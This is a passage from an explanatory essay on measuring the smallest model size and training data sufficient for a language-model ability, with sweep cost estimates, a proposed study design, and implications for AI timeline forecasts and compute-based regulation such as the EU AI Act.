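Formulas can replace most of this tuning. Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company StepFun, fitted formulas that give the best learning rate and batch size for a model's size and amount of data. On the 1-billion-parameter model, their settings came within 0.1% of the lowest loss found, while settings from three older formulas gave losses about 0.9% above it. Under the corrected loss formula, with a target loss of 2.5, a 0.9% error would make the size floor look about 10% too high, and a 0.1% error about 1% too high. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) describes a way to recover almost the same batch-size rule from 28% of the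 training runs.

However, a formula from one recipe may not suit another. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares its learning-rate rule with another developer's rule for the same optimizer. After a rough adjustment for different schedules, the paper's rule still gave a rate about 60% higher.

No small model in the grid above trains on more text than the starting model did, so the grid can't identify the smallest sufficient size. That search takes far more compute. A single run at a fifth of the compute-optimal size takes 14 times the optimal compute, more than the entire grid with three seeds.

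### Where cost is a good explanation

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A grid of 25 combinations of model size and training data that starts from this model, with three seeds each, would use as much compute as training the model eleven times. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes extensive tuning as infeasible for very large training runs, and it's reasonable to infer that a full sweep would also take too much compute.

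Cost is a weaker explanation for smaller models, because researchers have paid for sweeps of similar size to answer other questions. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models in nearly a million processor-hours, which they value at over $1 million. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues used about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to study how to choose training text. Outside language, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports over 20,000 training runs, including a sweep of models from 400,000 to 603 million parameters on datasets that varied in size by a factor of 250.

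The study of loss and ability by Du and colleagues indicates how much computation a sweep on harder tests would need. Their model with 1.5 billion parameters, which began to beat chance on exam questions and school mathematics, trained for eight days on 256 Nvidia A100 processors, or about 49,000 processor-hours. A grid of 25 combinations of model size and training data, with that run as the largest and three seeds for each combination, would take about 550,000 hours. That is fewer hours than Magnusson and colleagues used, although the A100 is an older and slower processor. An organisation with the computing budget of Magnusson and colleagues could therefore have found the point at which such models start to beat chance. Reaching a high score would take more processor time.

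### What developers gain

According to MIT EECS, researchers who build language models aim for the best performance within a budget. Meta also had the cost of use in mind when it trained its smaller Llama 3 models for longer than is compute-optimal. Epoch AI expects most customers' budgets to limit how large a model is worth serving.

These sources document what developers try to achieve, and a sweep serves those goals poorly. It uses much of its compute on models that miss the target, and a company can't sell those as having the capability. A model that barely reaches the target is also an unattractive product if a slightly larger one is better and costs little more to run.

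This reasoning applies more to companies than to universities, which don't need a product from each run. Academic researchers have run some of the studies that come closest to such a sweep, on grammar and artificial tasks. To study harder abilities, they have to pay for larger models and compete with other projects for the same processors.

### How quickly a minimum goes out of date

A new training method can make an old minimum obsolete. Kaplan and colleagues, and later Hoffmann and colleagues, recommended different ways to divide compute between model size and training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the later recommendation reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 at the scale of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

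Even correcting an error in the code can change a model's results. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, report that the open model family Pythia has two versions of its 6.9-billion-parameter model because the developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, and that the two versions' losses differ by 40%. When Choshen and colleagues fitted the loss formula to many model families, all five constants often differed dramatically between families.

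The speed of change is well documented, but it explains little about why laboratories rarely publish these sweeps. Formulas for loss also go out of date, yet researchers keep publishing them. A sweep could also have some lasting value if, as training recipes improve, the smallest sufficient model size remains roughly the same fraction of the compute-optimal size.

### Secrecy and unpublished experiments

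OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. A useful titration has to report most of those details, so secrecy is a documented obstacle for models like GPT-4. Companies may also keep training settings secret. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* found only one explicit formula for the best learning rate among the public reports it reviewed. But Meta published the size and token count of its largest Llama 3 model, and Li and colleagues, working at a company, published a large sweep. A laboratory could also publish a titration of small models without revealing anything about its best model.

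Laboratories run small sweeps that they don't fully publish. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a formula to results from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. OpenAI divided all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

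OpenAI published these results as plots in which GPT-4's training compute equals 1, so a reader can't work out the size of any model. Still, by 2023 OpenAI had some of the runs a titration needs, in a series of models trained the same way with programming scores from low to high. Meta likewise trained several small models on each candidate mixture of text and used them to predict how a large model trained on that mixture would perform.

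The lack of published sweeps of this kind is weak evidence that laboratories haven't run them. Some could probably estimate which model sizes and amounts of data suffice from their existing records. The estimate would be rough, because developers run their sweeps to predict the performance of a much larger model and don't need to test more models that score near a particular passing mark. OpenAI also had to leave out problems that its smallest models almost never solved, since it couldn't estimate such low success rates.

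### What outsiders can learn from released models

Anyone can choose a target score and test released models against it, which costs far less than training new ones. How much they can learn from this depends on how the developers varied model size and training data.

Pythia trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Smaller amounts are available only as checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A checkpoint usually does worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point, because the optimizer is still taking large steps. Using checkpoints would therefore overstate the amount of text needed.

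Magnusson and colleagues released 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections of text, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. But they planned to train every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so smaller models also had less text. If a smaller model fails, it may have needed more parameters or just more training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) has the same limitation, since its models, which range from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The release by Magnusson and colleagues is more useful for comparing collections of text, since it can be used to measure how much the smallest model size that passes changes from one collection to another.

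Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models that come closer to a grid. They chose four small designs after a search over 435 models, then trained each on three collections of text at up to eight ratios of tokens to parameters. These combinations and nine larger runs account for all 104 models, so no model was trained again with another seed.

Choshen and colleagues assembled the even broader MIT and IBM collection, which covers 485 models from more than 40 families. It includes losses for every model and test scores where developers had reported them. Models from different families usually differ in training text, architecture and training settings, so a search for the minimum has to stay within one family.

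| Test of a titration | Magnusson and colleagues | Gadre and colleagues | Choshen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target fixed in advance | no | no | no |
| Size and data varied independently | no | yes | in some families |
| Runs on both sides of the target | for easy targets | for easy targets | depends on the family |
| Settings tuned for each combination | by formula | only at 20 tokens per parameter | varies |
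| Repeated seeds | three, but two stop at 25% of training below 1 billion parameters | no | in some families |

Users of these models can fix the first failure by choosing a target before they look at the scores, but fixing the others would require new training runs.

### A feasible study

A first titration of a broader ability could use ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Magnusson and colleagues found that even very small models give useful information about performance on it, while standard mathematics tests were nearly uninformative at their scale. They also trained three models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma 1.7, a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. The target could be five percentage points below their average score. Scores at that size vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two points, so the starting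 model should pass reliably.

The study could then halve the model size four times and train the smaller models for longer, as long as no run uses more compute than the first. This gives 35 combinations, with 6 to 25,600 tokens per parameter. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, recommends covering a wide range of these ratios.

| Parameters | Tokens, doubling at each step | Combinations | Compute, in units of the first run |
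|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.25 to 100 billion | 5 | 1.94 |
| 500 million | 6.25 to 200 billion | 6 | 1.97 |
| 250 million | 6.25 to 400 billion | 7 | 1.98 |
| 125 million | 6.25 to 800 billion | 8 | 1.99 |
| 62.5 million | 6.25 billion to 1.6 trillion | 9 | 2.00 |

The researchers would train each combination with three seeds and count it as a pass if at least two reached the target. They would set the learning rate and batch size with a formula such as the one by Li and colleagues. *(Mis)Fitting* also recommends a fixed rule. Choosing the best of a few learning rates made the fitted curves less stable, perhaps because the true best rate lay between the options. That advice is about fitting curves, though, and a failure next to the boundary deserves more effort, so for each size the researchers would try eight other settings at the largest amount of text that failed.

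For each model size, the study would start with the largest amount of training text and halve it until two amounts in a row failed. It would stop trying smaller models once one failed on its longest run even after the extra tuning. The result would be the smallest sufficient model size for that recipe and compute limit, to the nearest factor of two.

The first run takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the full grid with three seeds takes about 1.8 × 10²². Gadre and colleagues needed roughly 1,000 A100 hours for 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, so the grid would take about 66,000 hours at the same rate. The extra tuning could raise the total to 155,000 hours at most. Epoch AI assumed a price of $3 an hour for the newer H200 processor, and at that price 155,000 hours would cost about $460,000. This estimate leaves out salaries, storage and failed runs, but it is less than half of what Li and colleagues say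 their sweep cost.

### Whether coding agents make it cheaper

AI coding agents could do much of the work of writing the training programs, starting runs and investigating failures. They can also search for smaller models with very little compute when each run is short. In Auto-Research Arena, a full search of up to 100 runs took at most about 17 hours of training on one A100.

The same kind of search would take a great deal of compute in the proposed study. The study's first run would take about 2,200 A100 hours, and 100 attempts at that scale would take 220,000, more than the rest of the study combined. Better search methods could reduce the number of attempts. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to shorten training, four methods cut it to 270 seconds, but one needed 12 attempts and another needed 99. Even 12 attempts for each of the 35 combinations would take four times as much compute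 as training each with three seeds.

Agents would be more useful for improving the recipe in short runs before the grid begins. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of ideas from the ten-minute searches and had it look for a better program using one-hour training runs. The program it found had as many parameters as the original and lowered the loss from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte, so some of the ideas also worked in runs six times as long. They might not help in runs of thousands of hours. Researchers running a grid would also have to search about equally at every model size, because agents can try far more ideas on the smallest models, and a recipe tuned mainly for those would make the larger ones look worse than they are.

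## What smaller sufficient models would imply for forecasts

If a careful search found that an ability needs far less training compute than today's developers use, forecasters might have reason to expect more advanced abilities sooner. A forecast may assume that an ability requires a certain amount of training compute, and predict that it will arrive when developers can afford that much. If the true requirement is lower, the ability could arrive earlier than predicted.

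The argument is about compute, but most of the evidence on sufficient models is about size, and a smaller model can take more compute to train. Under the corrected loss formula, halving a model's size and training it on more data to compensate takes about a quarter more compute, so the smaller model would have been slightly harder to train at an earlier date. A small model supports an earlier date only if training it also takes less compute.

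### Where the requirement enters

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces forecasts of this kind to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used an estimate of the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

The best-known recent version is by Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which in her account would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Epoch AI explains that the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so that a measurable quantity can stand in for the harder question of when such AI will arrive. Cotra's requirement is itself a minimum, namely the least compute that would have been enough with the methods of 2020. For models similar to current neural networks, she calculated it as

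training compute = F × H × K × N^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of work at human speed. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ per second and assumed that the model would need ten times as many. N is the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × N^α is the number of training examples, with α at about 0.8, and H is the number of seconds the model must act before it gets useful feedback. H was her largest source of uncertainty, because she considered values from one second to several years plausible.

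She combined this calculation with others that start from different facts about biology, and gave each a probability of being right.

| Starting point | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ operations, a brain's total up to about age 32, multiplied by roughly 1,000 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | feedback after seconds or minutes, about 10³¹ operations | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | feedback after hours or days | 30% |
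| Neural network, long tasks | feedback after months or years, about 10³⁸ operations | 15% |
| Genome | 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ operations, the total for all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | more compute than evolution used | 10% |

The three neural-network rows, which have 65% of the weight, all depend on model size. A smaller sufficient model wouldn't directly change the lifetime and evolution rows, because they include no assumption about size.

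In the neural-network rows, a model with a tenth of the parameters performs about a tenth of the operations per second and needs fewer examples by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, so training compute falls 63-fold. Cotra's formula describes what happens if the task turns out to need a less powerful network. Along the boundary between sufficient and insufficient models, by contrast, a smaller model needs more text.

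The faster the available compute grows, the less a smaller requirement moves the forecast date. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold cut in the requirement brings the date forward by log 10 / log g years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives two values of g for *effective compute*, which is real compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Cotra, and later Tom Davidson in his own model, projected that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

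| Change | Training compute needed | Shift at 3.6-fold growth | Shift at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement a tenth as large | 10 times less | 22 months earlier | 12 months earlier |
| Model a tenth as large in Cotra's formula | 63 times less | 39 months earlier | 21 months earlier |
| Model half as large through overtraining | 1.26 times more | 2 months later | 1 month later |

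An error in the requirement matters less when growth is fast. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so even a tenfold error is a small part of the distance, while the growth rate applies to all of it. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, and when an analyst put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Cotra's largest error was assuming that the efficiency of training methods improved by 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%. She had said she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

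Cotra thought it quite unlikely that a much smaller model would be enough. Our designs would have to be far more efficient than the brains that natural selection produced, and human technology in other fields usually does worse than its natural counterpart. She was also sceptical of designs with few parameters and a lot of computation per parameter, arguing that if they worked well, researchers would already have been using them to save money. One such design, the Tiny Recursive Model, has since worked on grid puzzles, but nobody has shown that this approach works for general abilities.

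She also argued that if a very low requirement were correct, some company would already have met it and made a fortune. She therefore gave almost no probability to requirements below 10²³ operations, the size of the largest training run she knew of, and reduced the probability of any up to 10²⁷. The same argument applies to any claim today that a powerful ability needs little compute. Whoever makes the claim has to explain why companies that already have that much compute haven't produced the ability. One possible explanation is that they haven't found the right training recipe, since the contests described earlier show that people can overlook large savings for some time.

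In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors method, but defends using its estimates to limit the plausible range of dates. Sufficient models suit this use because they also provide only bounds.

### First discovery and hindsight

A small model that appears after a large one may have depended on it. Epoch AI thinks that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. One simple way to do this, according to Epoch AI, is to have the large model generate a high-quality training set for the small one. For example, Eldan and Li trained their tiny models on children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

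Counting only the small model's own training can leave out much of the compute used to produce it. Suppose a developer has Meta's largest Llama 3 model generate a trillion tokens, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Train the model with 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
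| Have it write a trillion tokens | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Train the model with 8 billion parameters on them | 4.8 × 10²² |

Training the small model, the last step, takes about 0.1% of the total compute. If the small model had some new ability only because of its teacher, a forecaster who took 4.8 × 10²² operations as the requirement would have underestimated it by a factor of about 800. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the forecast would put the ability's arrival about five years too early. Adding all of the teacher's compute could overcorrect, because the teacher might also have been bigger than necessary.

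Some small models don't depend on larger ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the Tiny Recursive Model without a larger model's answers, so in principle someone could have trained it years earlier. The best programs in Auto-Research Arena also used no teacher in training, but AI agents running on Claude Opus 5 found them, and nobody could have used those agents before large models existed.

The minimum found in hindsight is therefore at most the amount needed to achieve an ability first. The larger amount, which includes the teacher model and the search for a training recipe, is the one to use for forecasting when an ability will first appear. The smaller amount is right for predicting when a university or a small company will be able to reproduce it.

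### Gains that a trend already includes

Many forecasters now plot measured performance against time and extend the line, instead of starting from a compute requirement. The research organisation METR, for example, measures performance by estimating how long a task can take a human before AI systems usually fail at it. Past results on such a plot reflect everything that improved the models, including more efficient training.

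A trend in effective compute already includes efficiency gains, so adding them to it would count them twice. Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If the target requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, the trend reaches it in 3.7 years. A forecaster who applied the 3-fold gain again would use 36-fold growth and predict 2.6 years, more than a year too soon.

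A titration could still inform such a forecast. If it showed that an ability needs only a tenth of the compute that developers use for it, developers would have room to keep improving efficiency on that ability 3-fold a year for at least two more years. That would make it safer to extrapolate the trend, but it wouldn't justify an earlier date unless there were also some reason to think developers will close this gap faster than they closed earlier ones.

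Cotra's forecast can go wrong in a similar way. It has one term for the compute needed with 2020 methods and another for later improvements. A better method invented in 2024 belongs in the second term. If a forecaster also used it to reduce the 2020 requirement, the same invention would bring the forecast date forward twice.

### Are large models wasteful?

People draw opposite conclusions when a small model matches a much larger one. Some conclude that most of the large model's parameters contributed little, so making models larger brings low returns. If they are right, existing abilities will become cheap, but growth in compute will produce fewer new ones than forecasters expect. Others conclude that the better training recipe behind the small model will help large models just as much, so leading models will become more capable on the same budget.

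The loss formula doesn't settle the dispute over whether returns are high or low. For compute-optimal models, the corrected fit implies that the excess loss is proportional to C^−0.178, where C is training compute. A recipe that makes training ten times as efficient at every scale would therefore cut the excess loss by about 34%. For a model with a loss of 2.00, this would reduce the total loss by only 3%, to 1.94. Forecasters could cite the 3% as evidence of low returns or the 34% as evidence of high returns, but the returns depend on which abilities the model gains between those two losses, which the formula doesn't predict.

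Researchers could separate the two views by training small, medium and large models with an old recipe and a new one, and measuring how much compute the new recipe saves at each size. If the saving shrinks as models grow, the recipe mostly repairs faults that only small models had. If it stays constant or increases, developers of large models benefit at least as much as developers of small ones. The researchers would also have to test the models on new questions, since a small model that had seen the test questions in training could look as good as a large one.

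The savings from Porian and colleagues' improved optimizer settings shrank with scale, and those from one of the token-saving programs in Auto-Research Arena shrank with longer training. Another program built from that contest's ideas kept its lead in longer runs, so whether savings last may depend on the improvement.

The size of commercial models is poor evidence either way, because it also reflects the cost of running them. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a company could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters at about $3,000 per million output tokens. At that price, the model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person for the same task. Epoch AI guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, would outperform it within most customers' budgets. A company could therefore stop enlarging its models even if larger ones would still be better.

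### How fast requirements fall

Researchers usually measure *algorithmic progress* by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same level of performance. Published estimates differ enormously.

| Source of the estimate | Reduction per year | Time for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | 1.3 times | 18 years |
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 9 years |
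| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | about 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | about 6 times | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

Cotra relied mainly on the image classifiers. According to her forecast, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten, the best classifier of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach AlexNet's accuracy. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimize directly for a task that no model can do yet. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have assumed faster progress, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few savings left, while developers working on the hardest tasks still had many to find.

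The estimate of about 3 covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers a later period and includes post-training, the fine-tuning and practice on tasks that follow pretraining. Post-training can raise test scores a lot with little extra compute, so including it should increase the estimate even if pretraining methods improve at the same rate.

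The methods differ too. MIRI's analysis draws a line through the most compute-efficient models of their time, not typical ones. It also measures catch-up progress, meaning the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. A developer who is catching up can distil the earlier model, copy published methods and practise on well-known tests. The first developer to reach a level has no such model to distil, and may not have published methods or well-known tests to use. A rate of 16 to 60 may therefore fairly describe how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls, but be far too high for how quickly a new ability comes within reach.

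Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, restated the MIRI author's prediction in terms of a particular model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 65.9 on a combined index of benchmarks. If the training compute needed for a similar score falls by a factor of 3 per year, a model would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations to match it a year later. A factor of 16 implies 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and a factor of 60 implies 6 × 10²². These predictions are far enough apart that even a rough estimate of one new model's training compute could rule out some of them.

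### Gains that depend on scale

All the estimates in the table treat progress as one number, but the saving may depend on how much compute a developer has. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions that gain came from.

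Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate reductions, including the one from switching to transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only a factor of 7.9. After adding other inventions, whose effects they estimated from earlier studies, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

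They then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether any saving in compute grew with scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, they estimated that it would need about 77 times as much at the largest compute budgets of 2017. The gap widened because the LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased. Removing the improvements made to transformers since 2017 hardly changed how fast the transformer's loss fell.

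The switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice was the other change that mattered more at large scale. When the effects of the two changes are extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, they explain most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, divided as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 352 times |
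| From that division of compute to the one by Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.7 times |
| Everything else | about 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the total. The most important one helped large models more than small ones, which is good evidence that the benefits of better recipes aren't limited to small models. It also qualifies the earlier finding by Hestness and colleagues that architectures don't change the exponents in the scaling laws. If some architectures do change them, a new one could also change how much smaller than the compute-optimal size a sufficient model can be.

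The result also changes what a yearly rate of progress means. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer and companies had only bought more processors, each year's best model would still have beaten an LSTM by a larger factor than the year before. A study would have reported steady algorithmic progress if it used the LSTM as its baseline, but none if it used the first transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and suggest that this growth may explain much of the apparent progress in methods. If so, forecasters who expect compute growth to slow should also expect measured algorithmic progress to slow.

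These conclusions depend on a long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million parameters to some of the largest ever trained. The 3,360-fold total is also well below 22,000. Better training text may explain part of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues left it out of the total because the estimates are so uncertain. The 22,000 may also be too high. They cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for a bias in the historical data could reduce it by about a factor of ten, which would lower the average from 2.5 times a year to about 2.

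A developer with little compute can't assume that the compute needed for a modest ability falls 3-fold a year, because much of the measured efficiency gain appears only in large training runs.

### Human learning as evidence

People are usually cited as proof that general intelligence needs less training than language models get. Cotra calculated that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens amount to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, while a teenager has encountered around 100 million words. In the terms used for language models, a human brain and a human childhood are together sufficient for human abilities.

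This is evidence about data, but only weak evidence about size. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each synapse counts as one parameter, a person has about a million parameters for every word heard by adolescence, while a compute-optimal language model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. People would then be at the extreme of the boundary between sufficient and insufficient systems where the system is very large and the data are scarce.

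Current training recipes work poorly with only 100 million tokens of text. Under the corrected loss formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 4.3 nats per token after one pass through that text. A model with 4 million parameters could match that with unlimited text. Repeating the text and using stronger weight decay would lower the loss, but no known recipe teaches a model nearly as much as a person learns from so few words.

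The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, collects the usual explanations for the difference and rejects all of them:

- People also learn from sight, sound and touch. But most of that input is repetitive, and people who are born blind or deaf often have normal reasoning ability.
- Children choose what to learn. But they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times, and they explore a new game largely at random.
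- People have bodies. But training models on data from robots has not helped them with other tasks, while robots have gained a lot from language models.
- Biological neurons have a better design or learning rule. But the biologically plausible learning rules that researchers have tried do no better than the standard method, and human brains look like enlarged versions of other primates' brains.

Neural networks can sometimes learn from little data, which makes the puzzle harder. Gwern points to cases in which they learn about as much as people or animals do from the same small amount of data, including an experiment that compared a transformer with newborn chicks raised in virtual reality. A pretrained network can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

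Gwern proposes that brains learn from little data because they are so large. He suggests training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with a very high learning rate, so that they can't simply memorise their examples. They would do badly until late in training and then generalise well. He rates the idea "unlikely", and nobody has tested it at the scale he has in mind. If it were right, it would reduce the minimum amount of training data needed, but it would not help people run capable models on small hardware, because the method requires trillions of parameters.

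Counting synapses as parameters is questionable. Gwern notes that many neuroscientists' results suggest that one synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters, which would make language models surprisingly small for what they can do. GPT-3 has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and he doubts that it knows or does only a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does. There is also evidence that brains have more capacity than they need. Some children develop well after surgeons remove half of the brain, and ravens and parrots do very well with tiny brains. A brain also has to control a body. By the estimate Cotra uses, a synapse fires at most about twice a second, whereas a dense language model uses every parameter for every token.

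Comparing how much data babies and language models need is also imperfect, because babies don't start from random settings as language models do. Evolution may have given them some understanding of faces, objects and language. But it can't have set most of their synapses, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, or one bit for every 17,000 synapses. What people inherit must be closer to a recipe than to a trained model, and evolution used a vast amount of computation to find that recipe.

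A comparison of total compute also suggests that current training methods are inefficient. By Cotra's estimate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 38 times as many to train, and it couldn't do everything an adult can. Either its training was much less efficient than human development, or the estimate for the brain is too low. Human learning therefore gives forecasters a reason to allow for a large fall in requirements, but it doesn't help them predict when that fall would happen.

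### Spread and compute thresholds

Making an ability cheaper to reproduce matters mainly because more people can then have it. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and by December 2024 anyone could download Llama 3.3, which outperformed it in Epoch AI's comparison. On those tests, an open model with 70 billion parameters therefore trailed the leading commercial model by at most 21 months. Other abilities may take longer to spread, especially factual knowledge, which depends more on model size.

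Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people don't need to train it. Its size then matters more than its training compute, because size determines what hardware they need. At 16 bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, while the 1.8 trillion that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-4 would take up 3.6 terabytes. Overtraining therefore makes a capability easier to spread, because it uses extra training compute to fit that capability into a smaller model.

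Falling requirements also weaken laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Llama 3.3 outperformed GPT-4, but if it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, like the earlier Llama 3 model of the same size, it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and is below the threshold.

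The estimates of algorithmic progress can be used to calculate how soon models below such a threshold could match an ability first seen above it. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers could reproduce it below the threshold after about 25 months if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, 15 months at 6-fold, 10 months at 16-fold and 7 months at 60-fold.

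Lawmakers foresaw part of this problem, so the Act lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. The Act's preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that generated the data, which was more than 97% of the total in the example above. A threshold on training compute also doesn't cover reasoning at the time of use, which can make a smaller model as capable as a larger one.

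Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. To monitor the most advanced models, where new abilities are likely to appear first, it should rise as leading developers use more compute. To control a particular dangerous ability, it should fall as that ability takes less compute to reproduce, and it will eventually cover many harmless models trained by small organisations. Finding the smallest model and the least training data that produce the dangerous ability would help regulators decide how low to set the threshold, but they would have to repeat the work whenever training recipes improved, and publishing the smallest recipe that works would make the ability easier to copy.
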